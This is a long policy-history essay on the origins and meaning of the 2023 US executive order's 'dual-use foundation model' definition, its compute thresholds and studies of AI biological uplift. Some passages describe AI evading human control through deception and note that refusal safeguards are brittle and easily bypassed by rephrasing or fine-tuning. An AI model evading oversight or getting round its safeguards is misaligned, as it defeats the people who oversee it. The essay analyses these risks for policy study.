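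*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI deserved special attention mainly because it could reduce the skilled labour needed for an attack. A fraudulent email written for one particular victim works better than one sent to thousands, but someone has to research the victim. If software does the research, a criminal can tailor emails to thousands of people. The paper predicted the same change in other kinds of attack, and grouped the dangers as digital, physical and political. In one of its invented scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry. The paper focused on criminals, terrorists and repressive governments, and had no separate heading for biological weapons.

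*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended that AI researchers adopt good practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker before telling the public. It also suggested further study of three measures: assessing the risks of some papers before publication, licensing access to sensitive systems centrally, and monitoring the resources that AI development needs. The first resembles the early review that the Fink committee had wanted in biology, and the third resembles the reporting of computing power that the 2023 order later required, though these similarities don't show that either idea was copied.

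The report covered only deliberate attacks, not algorithmic bias or mass unemployment. Brundage and colleagues said algorithmic bias had already received more attention than malicious use.

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. It published a paper about the model and a small version of it, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. In its announcement, it pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long argued about responsible publication. OpenAI also employed Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 paper, and Miles Brundage had since joined them.

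OpenAI used "dual-use" in its biosecurity sense. The biosecurity board had wanted to withhold the methods of the H5N1 studies, whereas OpenAI described its method and withheld the full trained model. This gave limited protection, since anyone with enough money could follow the description. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released a copy that they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, and some academics complained that it kept them from studying the model. The delay made the release of model weights a question of dual-use policy.

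In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed that research on powerful language models should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They quoted the export regulations and the biosecurity definition side by side and chose the biosecurity definition. They suggested looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm "via malevolent or negligent use", rather than a mere possibility of harm, which even a kitchen knife has.

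The paper then takes the biosecurity board's seven categories of worrying experiments and looks for an equivalent of each in AI. Research that makes a pathogen more harmful corresponds to a model that improves disinformation or cyberattacks. Research that defeats a vaccine corresponds to models that advance faster than the tools for detecting machine-written text. The paper cites the H5N1 experiments, in which scientists made viruses not found in nature, to answer the objection that dangerous microbes occur naturally while AI systems are made by people.

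The DURC label fits AI less closely than the matching categories suggest. The biosecurity definition excludes accidents, whereas "negligent use" includes them, and the AI version of the vaccine category covers errors that a model inserts into medical or legal text without anyone intending them or misapplying research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge that part of the label's appeal is political. They think it would make the public and politicians take generative AI more seriously, and that nobody should underestimate its "symbolic value".

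The paper explicitly draws on biosecurity and cites the 2018 report. But it is poor evidence of what the order's drafters were reading, because its current version cites the order.

### Officials and the civil-military sense

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not yet subject to export controls. ("Foundational" here is unrelated to "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers introduced in 2021.) That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comment. It listed 14 candidate fields, including biotechnology, quantum computing, hypersonics and AI. Under AI it named 11 subfields, including computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and the faking of audio and video.

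That was a large part of the field. Companies and universities objected that much of the work was already public, that laboratories abroad could do it too, and that broad controls would mainly hurt American research.

The first control on AI software to come out of this effort, in January 2020, was tiny by comparison. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images, and only if the software met every one of four conditions:

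- it had a graphical interface in which the user picked out examples of the object;
- it adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation;
- it trained the network on them;
- it used the trained network to find matching objects in new images.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. A program that did the same job from typed commands fell outside the rule.

This was a clear case of the civil-military sense. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) notes that image analysis can be used both to assess damage to buildings and to choose targets. In a little over a year, the bureau went from asking about all of natural language processing to controlling one kind of mapping software, probably because nobody had found a description of general AI that an exporter could apply.

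The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress created in 2018, used the term in the same sense. Its final report of March 2021 called AI the quintessential dual-use technology, because faster and more accurate machine judgment gives an advantage in any field, civilian or military. The report's discussion of export controls focused on the equipment for making advanced chips, which few companies could supply.

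One of the commissioners was Jason Matheny. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Buchanan from the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded. He then became president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the government. In a statement to the House intelligence committee, published by RAND, he named synthetic biology and AI as two significant threats to national security.

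Buchanan spent 2021 and 2022 working on export controls for advanced chips. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group had arrived at the White House convinced that computing power would decide the course of AI. He says they justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that their case did not depend on any belief in very powerful AI. Nuclear weapons and codebreaking were the old reasons for controlling supercomputers. Buchanan later moved to the White House chief of staff's office and worked on domestic AI policy as well, so at least one person with recent experience of dual-use controls was close to the order. His move is a documented link between the fields, but it doesn't show who wrote which parts of the order.

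### The summer of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring Congress was holding hearings on what such models might do. Witnesses repeatedly raised the risk of biological weapons, which the 2018 report had barely touched. In April, Matheny told lawmakers that applying large models to cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation "poses grave risks" (FCW, *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, 2023). In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, and suggested the ability to help create novel biological agents as one threshold for requiring a license. In July, Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, told the same subcommittee that existing models could supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological weapon,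 though incompletely and unreliably, and that within two or three years they might supply all of it.

The export control and biosecurity senses of "dual-use" overlap on biological weapons, since the export control sense also covers weapons of mass destruction. An official who had learned the term in either field could apply it to a chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen. Officials from the two fields would have agreed much less about applying it to AI used for fraud or biased hiring.

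On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. The first was to test new models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. In OpenAI's published version, quoted by Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the tests cover ways a system can "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry "frontier" at the time. Buchanan later said in an interview that the October order built on the commitments.

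"Frontier" was the usual word in the summer of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its four examples of such capabilities were allowing a non-expert to "design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation".

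The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has three examples, and two of them closely match the paper's list. The first, as reproduced in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), is "lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons. This reads like the paper's example combined with the companies' commitment. The third is the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which differs from the end of the paper's phrase by one word. The cyber example is less close, although the order and the paper's footnote both refer to vulnerability "discovery and exploitation". The order's definition omits the paper's remaining example, disinformation.

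Two people are very unlikely to have come up with "through means of deception" independently, so some borrowing is nearly certain. Who borrowed from whom is less certain than the dates suggest, because the drafters and the paper could both have drawn on an earlier document.

The people overlap too. The frontier paper's 24 authors include Brundage and Shahar Avin, who were lead authors on the 2018 report; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had sat on the National Security Commission with Matheny; and Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama. The paper says that not every author endorses every claim. Still, by July 2023 people from misuse research, the Commission and export control had put their names to one proposal, which used the word "frontier".

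### RAND and the drafting of the order

RAND had put forward detailed proposals shortly before the order. On September 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there and a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The witness list in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) also includes Gregory Allen, another of the 2018 authors. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, recommended six measures:

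1. Owners of very large computing clusters would report them to the government, secure them and check their customers.
2. Developers of powerful models would protect them from theft, perhaps starting with models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
3. Independent assessors would examine these models for threats to national security, and the government could hold back unsafe ones.
4. Companies and agencies would have a legally protected way to share safety problems.
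5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines would check their customers.
6. Somebody would screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length for dangerous sequences.

The last two come from biosecurity, and the first resembles the export controls on computers. Alstott calls the models "frontier" and never uses "dual-use".

Senator Ted Cruz, an opponent and the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), gave the fullest public description of RAND's part in the order. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, he accused RAND of an "outsized role" in the drafting. He relied largely on Politico, which had reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers safety and security. Cruz added that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days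 before Biden signed the order, and that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller contribution, initial recommendations for some provisions, and later said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order.

These accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Neither side denies that RAND sent the White House proposals, and a recommendation can take the form of a written draft. Cruz's comparison of the order with the testimony is accurate about most of the subjects but not about the powers. Alstott wanted something like the federal review of rocket launches, with authority to stop a release. The order required companies to report their test results but gave no official the power to block a model. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in both the testimony and the order, but Gupta and colleagues' comparison of policy documents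 also finds it in the July frontier paper, so RAND may not have been the source.

Cruz also objected to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Cruz wrongly called the foundation the charitable arm of AI companies. Its main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, although the Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The funding is a fair reason to ask whose priorities reached the White House, but it doesn't help explain the term "dual-use", because the people paid with it were saying "frontier".

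### Who chose "dual-use"?

No published account seems to establish who proposed the term "dual-use foundation model" or why the White House preferred it to the alternatives. The reporting on RAND does not answer either question, because Politico singled out section 4 and the definition is in section 3.

The nearest known precursor addressed to the White House is a July 2023 submission from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which responded to a request from the White House science office. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence" Request for Information*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) call the models "frontier", but write that "the dual-use nature of such models" makes it hard to say which ones the government should regulate. They cite the biosecurity policy on DURC and the State Department's arms export rules as examples of how the government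 already manages scientific research with both benefits and security risks. They also propose a threshold based on the computation used in training. The submission contains all the pieces of the order's phrase, but Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford had already paired the two terms in 2022, in a technical paper with "harmful dual uses of foundation models" in its title. The order's drafters could also have joined the terms without having read either document.

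The reasons for rejecting the alternatives are easier to guess. Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's AI Act used it differently, and American officials might have done the same. A "frontier" model can stop being one merely because a competitor builds a better one. "Dual-use" was familiar to the Commerce Department, which would collect the companies' reports, and it suggested national security, which suited an order that relied on a defence statute to require those reports. This last explanation is attractive, but it is inferred from how well the term fitted, not from any known statement by a drafter.

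Some evidence also suggests that the choice of term meant less to the drafters than it later did to commentators. Gupta and colleagues find the order's definition closer to the accepted meaning of "general purpose" than to that of "dual-use". *Regulatory Markets* (2023) treats the new term simply as the order's name for frontier models. In a December 2024 interview with Buchanan, Allen remarked that the administration had embraced the term "frontier AI", and Buchanan went on to use "frontier" himself.

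## What was a "dual-use foundation model"?

Section 3(k) of the order legally defined a "dual-use foundation model." The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The AI model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The definition included three examples of such tasks and a sentence about safeguards.

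### Where the clauses came from

The opening clauses come from computer science and closely follow the Stanford researchers' 2021 definition of a foundation model, including the remark that such models generally use self-supervision. "Broad data" excludes a system trained only on chest X-rays. In self-supervision, nobody has to label the training data because the data already contain the right answers. For example, a model can be trained to predict the next word of a web page, and the page itself contains the correct word. Because the order says "generally", self-supervision is typical of the class but not required.

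Neither export control nor biosecurity has similar clauses, and the breadth clause is contrary to export control practice. For example, the image-analysis software that Commerce controlled in 2020 would have been too narrow to meet the definition in section 3(k).

The parameter count looks more like export control. Parameters are mostly a model's weights, and "at least tens of billions" is a numerical threshold for the item itself, which an official can check without knowing who the buyer is. But the old computer limits measured what a machine could do, while a parameter count measures only a model's size.

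The performance clause covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at the risky tasks. Export controls also use performance as a criterion, though usually with a numerical threshold. The word "easily" has a closer parallel in biosecurity, where the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) covers only results that someone could "directly" misapply. Both words exclude cases where misuse would take too much further work.

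Paul Scharre explained the reason for the clause in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary on the order by staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Training a foundation model could cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one could cost a few hundred. Companies often train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove that training just as cheaply. Without the clause, a company could have argued that a model trained to refuse was no longer good at the dangerous task.

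The list of things at risk comes from a different source, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The order's phrase "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" is taken almost word for word from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on those things. The order cites that definition a few lines earlier, in section 3(i). The test of harm therefore came from homeland security law, which is probably why it covers the economy and public health but does not mention the military.

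The definition in Section 3(k) also never mentions a civilian or beneficial use, though both older meanings of "dual-use" require one. It describes only the feared use, unless "applicable across a wide range of contexts" is meant to cover the civilian or beneficial one. Without the term "dual-use", the definition describes a large general-purpose model that is dangerous.

### The three examples

Export control and biosecurity are both plausible sources of the first example, a model that substantially lowers the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons for non-experts. The reference to non-experts matches biosecurity after 2001 more closely, because the foreign weapons programmes that export controls were meant to slow had many experts.

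The cyber example concerns models that automatically find flaws in software and exploit them against many targets. Export control, unlike biosecurity, had dealt with something similar. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for delivering and commanding "intrusion software" to their dual-use list. The United States adopted its version in 2021, with exemptions for people who share information about flaws in order to fix them.

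This is also the example that best fits the ordinary meaning of "dual-use", because the White House wanted to use the capability it feared to defend its own systems. Section 4.3(b) of the same order told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI, including large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems.

The last example, "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation, has no precedent in export controls or biosecurity. In both fields, a person uses the technology to do harm. The closest parallel in biology is a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, but the DURC definition didn't cover accidents.

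The wording also leaves unclear whether a model "permitting" the evasion of control helps a person get around oversight or gets around it by itself. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications policy, took the second reading. In a note to the *Glossary* of its 2024 report on open models, NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and declined to discuss it in depth because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That was a fair description of agents in 2024, but it was out of date by 2026.

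### Safeguards did not take a model out of the class

The definition's final sentence says that a model counts as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer provides it with "technical safeguards" meant to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. Biosecurity and export controls had similar rules. A research project with a plan to reduce its risk was still DURC, and a computer licensed with conditions was still a controlled item.

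The rule had a practical basis. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle". A model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rephrases the request or adds text to it. If the model's weights are public, a user can remove the safeguards altogether and share the altered version.

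Good safeguards therefore did not exempt a model from the definition. They could still count in the developer's favor at the reporting stage, because companies had to describe the measures they had taken along with their test results. The definition seems to treat removing dangerous material from the training data differently, because the model may then never acquire the capability. Such a model would meet the definition only if someone could easily add the capability through further training.

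### The reporting thresholds

Fitting the definition did not in itself oblige a company to do anything. The main duty was in section 4.2(a), which relied on the Defense Production Act. It required companies to report on the training, ownership, security and testing of "potential" dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three interim thresholds applied:

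- for any model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a computing cluster in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 gigabits a second, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The definition in Section 3(k) concerns what a model can do. The figure of 10^26, which people often treat as part of that definition, belongs to the separate thresholds for how much computation went into training. Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that a company can calculate that amount before training starts, when it can't yet know what the model will be good at.

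According to Scharre, administration officials said they chose 10^26 to catch future systems, not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre wrote that the computation used in large training runs was doubling roughly every ten months, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes just under two years. Unlike the old computer limits, which the government kept raising to make room for machines already on the market, this threshold started above existing systems.

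The cluster threshold follows from the model threshold. Chips rarely work at full speed in training, and Tim Fist, in the same CNAS commentary, assumed 30 percent of the maximum:

10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 10^20) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

A cluster at the limit, which Fist estimated at around 50,000 of the best chips of the time, could train a model at the limit in under six weeks. He also noted a weakness, which was that a smaller data centre could train the same model if its owner was willing to wait longer.

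The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Fist thought this made sense, because specialised biological models offered a clear way to do great harm soon. He cited a well-known paper in which researchers ran a drug-discovery AI system "in reverse" to find poisons. The example is awkward because that system designed small chemical molecules, not proteins or genes, and needed very little computing power. Either fact would have put it outside the biological threshold.

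### Two worked examples

A common rule of thumb gives the computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, such as a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

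Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and let anyone download the weights. It reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta gave the same total. This put the largest open model of its day at 38 percent of the general threshold, and Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Section 3(k) was a separate test. The model met the requirement for breadth and was many times the required size, but it is less clear whether it met the requirement for dangerous performance. Meta reported that the model gave no significant help with planning chemical or biological attacks, but because the weights were public, the test also depended on what other people could easily turn the model into.

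ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced a month earlier, generates proteins. The company reported that the largest version had 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, more than ten times the biological threshold. Applied to those figures, the rule gives about 1.8 trillion training tokens. That exceeds the 771 billion unique tokens in the company's data because training often repeats the same data. A single pass through the data would have taken about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, still above the threshold.

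| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 10^26 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^26 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Yes |

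The ESM3 result depends on the phrase "primarily biological sequence data", which the order does not define. EvolutionaryScale also trained the model on the shapes and functions of proteins, though most readers would probably still say that the threshold applied. But ESM3 works only on proteins, so it is hard to call it "applicable across a wide range of contexts", and it was probably not a dual-use foundation model. The order required reports on potential dual-use foundation models, but its threshold for biological models mostly covered models that did not fit that definition. Llama 3.1 405B fit the definition much better, but the order's thresholds did not require a report on it.

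### How agencies used the phrase

Section 4.6 of the order required the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights anyone could download. The department's NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, received 332 responses, and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that July.

NTIA saw three consequences of releasing weights. Other people can alter the model, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can't take the model back or see who is using it. Users can run it on their own machines, which protects their data but makes misuse harder to detect. Open weights also let researchers and companies with less money take part in AI development, and they reduce the control of a few large developers. NTIA wanted to judge these effects by "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open weights add to what people can already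 do with closed models and other technology.

NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act, and it chose monitoring. It recommended that the government "not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for these models "at this time", because it thought the evidence was not good enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, partly through research and perhaps compulsory audits, to set thresholds for action, and to measure how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. That delay matters because, as NTIA acknowledged, evidence that a model is dangerous might arrive only after somebody has released it.

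NTIA used the term loosely. Its glossary reproduced the definition in section 3(k), then said NTIA would use "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model". It did so even though it acknowledged that AI researchers use the shorter term more broadly, with no minimum number of parameters, and that not all foundation models "necessarily display 'dual-use' capabilities".

In practice, size seems to have decided whether a model counted as a dual-use foundation model. NTIA gave foundation models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what fell outside the order's definition. It called Mixtral 8x7b, a model from the French company Mistral AI with about 47 billion parameters, a dual-use foundation model. It did so in a passage about how Mistral distributed the weights by file sharing, and NTIA named no dangerous task there at which the model excelled.

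The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and housed the AI Safety Institute, had the job of writing guidance. It published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in July 2024. After more than 70 experts commented, NIST published a second draft on January 15, 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

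The draft was voluntary guidance for developers. Its seven objectives ranged from identifying how someone might misuse a model, to measuring the risk and reducing it before release, to disclosing what the developer had done. Like NTIA, the U.S. AI Safety Institute shortened the term to "foundation model" after the first mention. The draft covered only deliberate misuse and expressly excluded accidents, so its scope was close to that of DURC and largely excluded models that evade control by themselves. But the misuses it listed included sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people, which section 3(k) of the order does not mention.

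President Trump rescinded the order five days after the second draft appeared. Later that month he issued another order (Federal Register, 2025), directing his advisers to review "immediately" everything agencies had done under the old one. NIST still kept the comment period open until March 15. The rescission did not remove the draft's whole legal basis, because the draft also rested on a 2020 statute and an October 2024 presidential memorandum.

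NIST appears not to have finished AI 800-1 or formally withdrawn it. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. In November 2026 the agency's AI centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on a new draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) does not have "dual-use" in its title, and it is unclear whether the agency intends it to replace AI 800-1. NIST's computer security glossary still has the old definition, including the sentence on safeguards, in its entry *dual-use foundation model*.

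### Objections to the wording

Section 3(k) excludes harmless models, however large, so its definition does not presume that every large general model is dangerous. Export control also applies the "dual-use" label to lasers and machine tools without accusing anyone. The name can still seem to treat a large general model as something like a weapon before anyone has tested it, and this complaint has more force against NTIA's usage. Officials could count a model's parameters in a moment, but experts needed months to find out whether it would help a novice make a pathogen, so it was easy to use size as a proxy for danger. The reporting duty had a similar difficulty. Companies had to report the tests that would show whether a model was dangerous, so the duty could apply only to "potential" members of the class.

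The parameter floor is harder to defend. "Tens of billions" could mean ten or twenty, and NTIA chose ten with no guidance in the order. More seriously, size had become a poor guide to ability. Llama 3.1 8B falls below the floor, but Meta trained it with more than twice the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which is about twenty times larger. The Llama model also does much better on standard tests of knowledge. The U.S. AI Safety Institute itself wrote that parameters, data and computation have "limited precision" as predictors of what a model can do, and that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models.

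The floor was easy to check and spared students and small companies any doubt about their status. It was one of several conditions, so meeting it was not enough to bring a model under the definition. But a floor that excludes dangerous small models is a defect in a security rule, and this one would have been difficult to fix because it was part of the definition, which only the President could change. The Secretary of Commerce could update only the reporting thresholds.

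"Could be easily modified" sets no limit on money, skill or time. Scharre's figures suggest what the drafters had in mind, since a few hundred dollars is around a hundred-thousandth of what it cost to train a large model. But the text doesn't state such a limit, and a developer who releases weights can't know what methods other people will invent next year, so almost any capable model might qualify. Still, "easily" has to mean something, as "directly" does in biosecurity, and officials would have defined it through guidance and particular cases. They had less than fifteen months to do so. A limit set as a share of the original training cost would also have been clumsy, but companies could have applied it from the first day.

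The conflict between the two older senses of "dual-use" did not affect the legal duties, because in law a defined term means what its definition says.

The agencies that explained the term to the public followed the definition less strictly. NIST announced in July 2024 that foundation models are sometimes called dual-use "because of their potential for both benefit and harm", a broad version of the biosecurity sense. That may help explain why guidance on these models covered fake intimate images, even though the order had defined the class by serious risks to the nation. The same guidance also uses the older export control meaning when it mentions controls on "physical dual-use materials" in discussing how to prevent an attack.

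## How strong was the evidence behind the national-security case?

The national-security case for regulating capable AI models depended on three claims, though the 2023 order never set them out as an argument:

- Capable models lower the skill a person needs to do mass harm.
- The help they add is large compared with what search engines, textbooks and other existing tools already give.
- The government can reduce the danger by acting through the companies that develop the models.

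A chatbot that answers a dangerous question correctly is evidence only for the claim about skill. Someone who could have found the same answer in a library is no more dangerous for having asked a chatbot. The claim about added help concerns marginal risk, the standard that NTIA applied to open weights. In simplified form:

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success

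Trials need a comparison group to measure the difference in the brackets. They do not measure whether access to a model leads more people to try. If a success could kill very many people, a difference too small for any trial to detect might still matter.

### What was known around the order

When President Biden signed the order, the best-known experiment was one that used drug-discovery software to search for poisons, which Fist cited in discussing the biological threshold. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) had reported it the year before. In six hours, the software generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*.

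These were predictions, and the researchers did not make the molecules. The experiment had no comparison group, and professional drug designers ran it. It was good evidence that someone could use a medical tool to cause harm, but weak evidence about non-experts, the people in the order's example. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". If attackers already know of more poisons than they can make or use, a longer list adds little risk.

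The evidence on language models was thinner. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave dual-use information to non-scientists. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that the exercise had no control group. Company leaders also gave warnings, as Dario Amodei did in his Senate testimony that July. The controlled trials came after the order.

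*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported a RAND exercise in which 15 small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND compared how viable their plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups (P = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 percent of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk".

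OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to complete written tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the biologists with GPT-4 were on average 0.88 points more accurate than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 were 0.25 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

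A small trial that fails to find a difference has not shown that there is none, but some readers took the result as a finding of no effect. One forum user wrote in the title of a post that the "OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs" on the viability of bioterrorism. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both studies were so limited that people should treat them mainly as a guide to better research. Both studies tested plans and answers without requiring participants to make anything work.

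### Precaution in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such help.

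This meant that safety had to be proven. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal trials showed "notable uplift" in planning to acquire a bioweapon and contributed to its decision. It adds that earlier trials of this kind had been extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

An anonymous practising biologist argued for the opposite burden of proof in *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), a guest post for Cremieux Recueil. The biologist holds that all technology is dual-use, so Anthropic has to show that the harm from AI in biology is unusually large relative to the benefit. The biologist also feared that the company's warnings would lead to restrictions on ordinary research, as its calls for regulation had preceded the June 2026 directive that put export controls on AI models. The disagreement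 is partly about values, because two people can accept the same uncertain evidence and still differ over who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

### At the computer and at the bench

Two studies from February 2026 reached very different results with models of about the same age.

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training, did coding tasks either with models or with only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had 15 to 30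 minutes per question and no models. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

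Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how healthy cells look, or how to keep a sample sterile, by watching someone. Over the study, people with access came to consider the models less useful, while those without access increasingly thought they were missing out.

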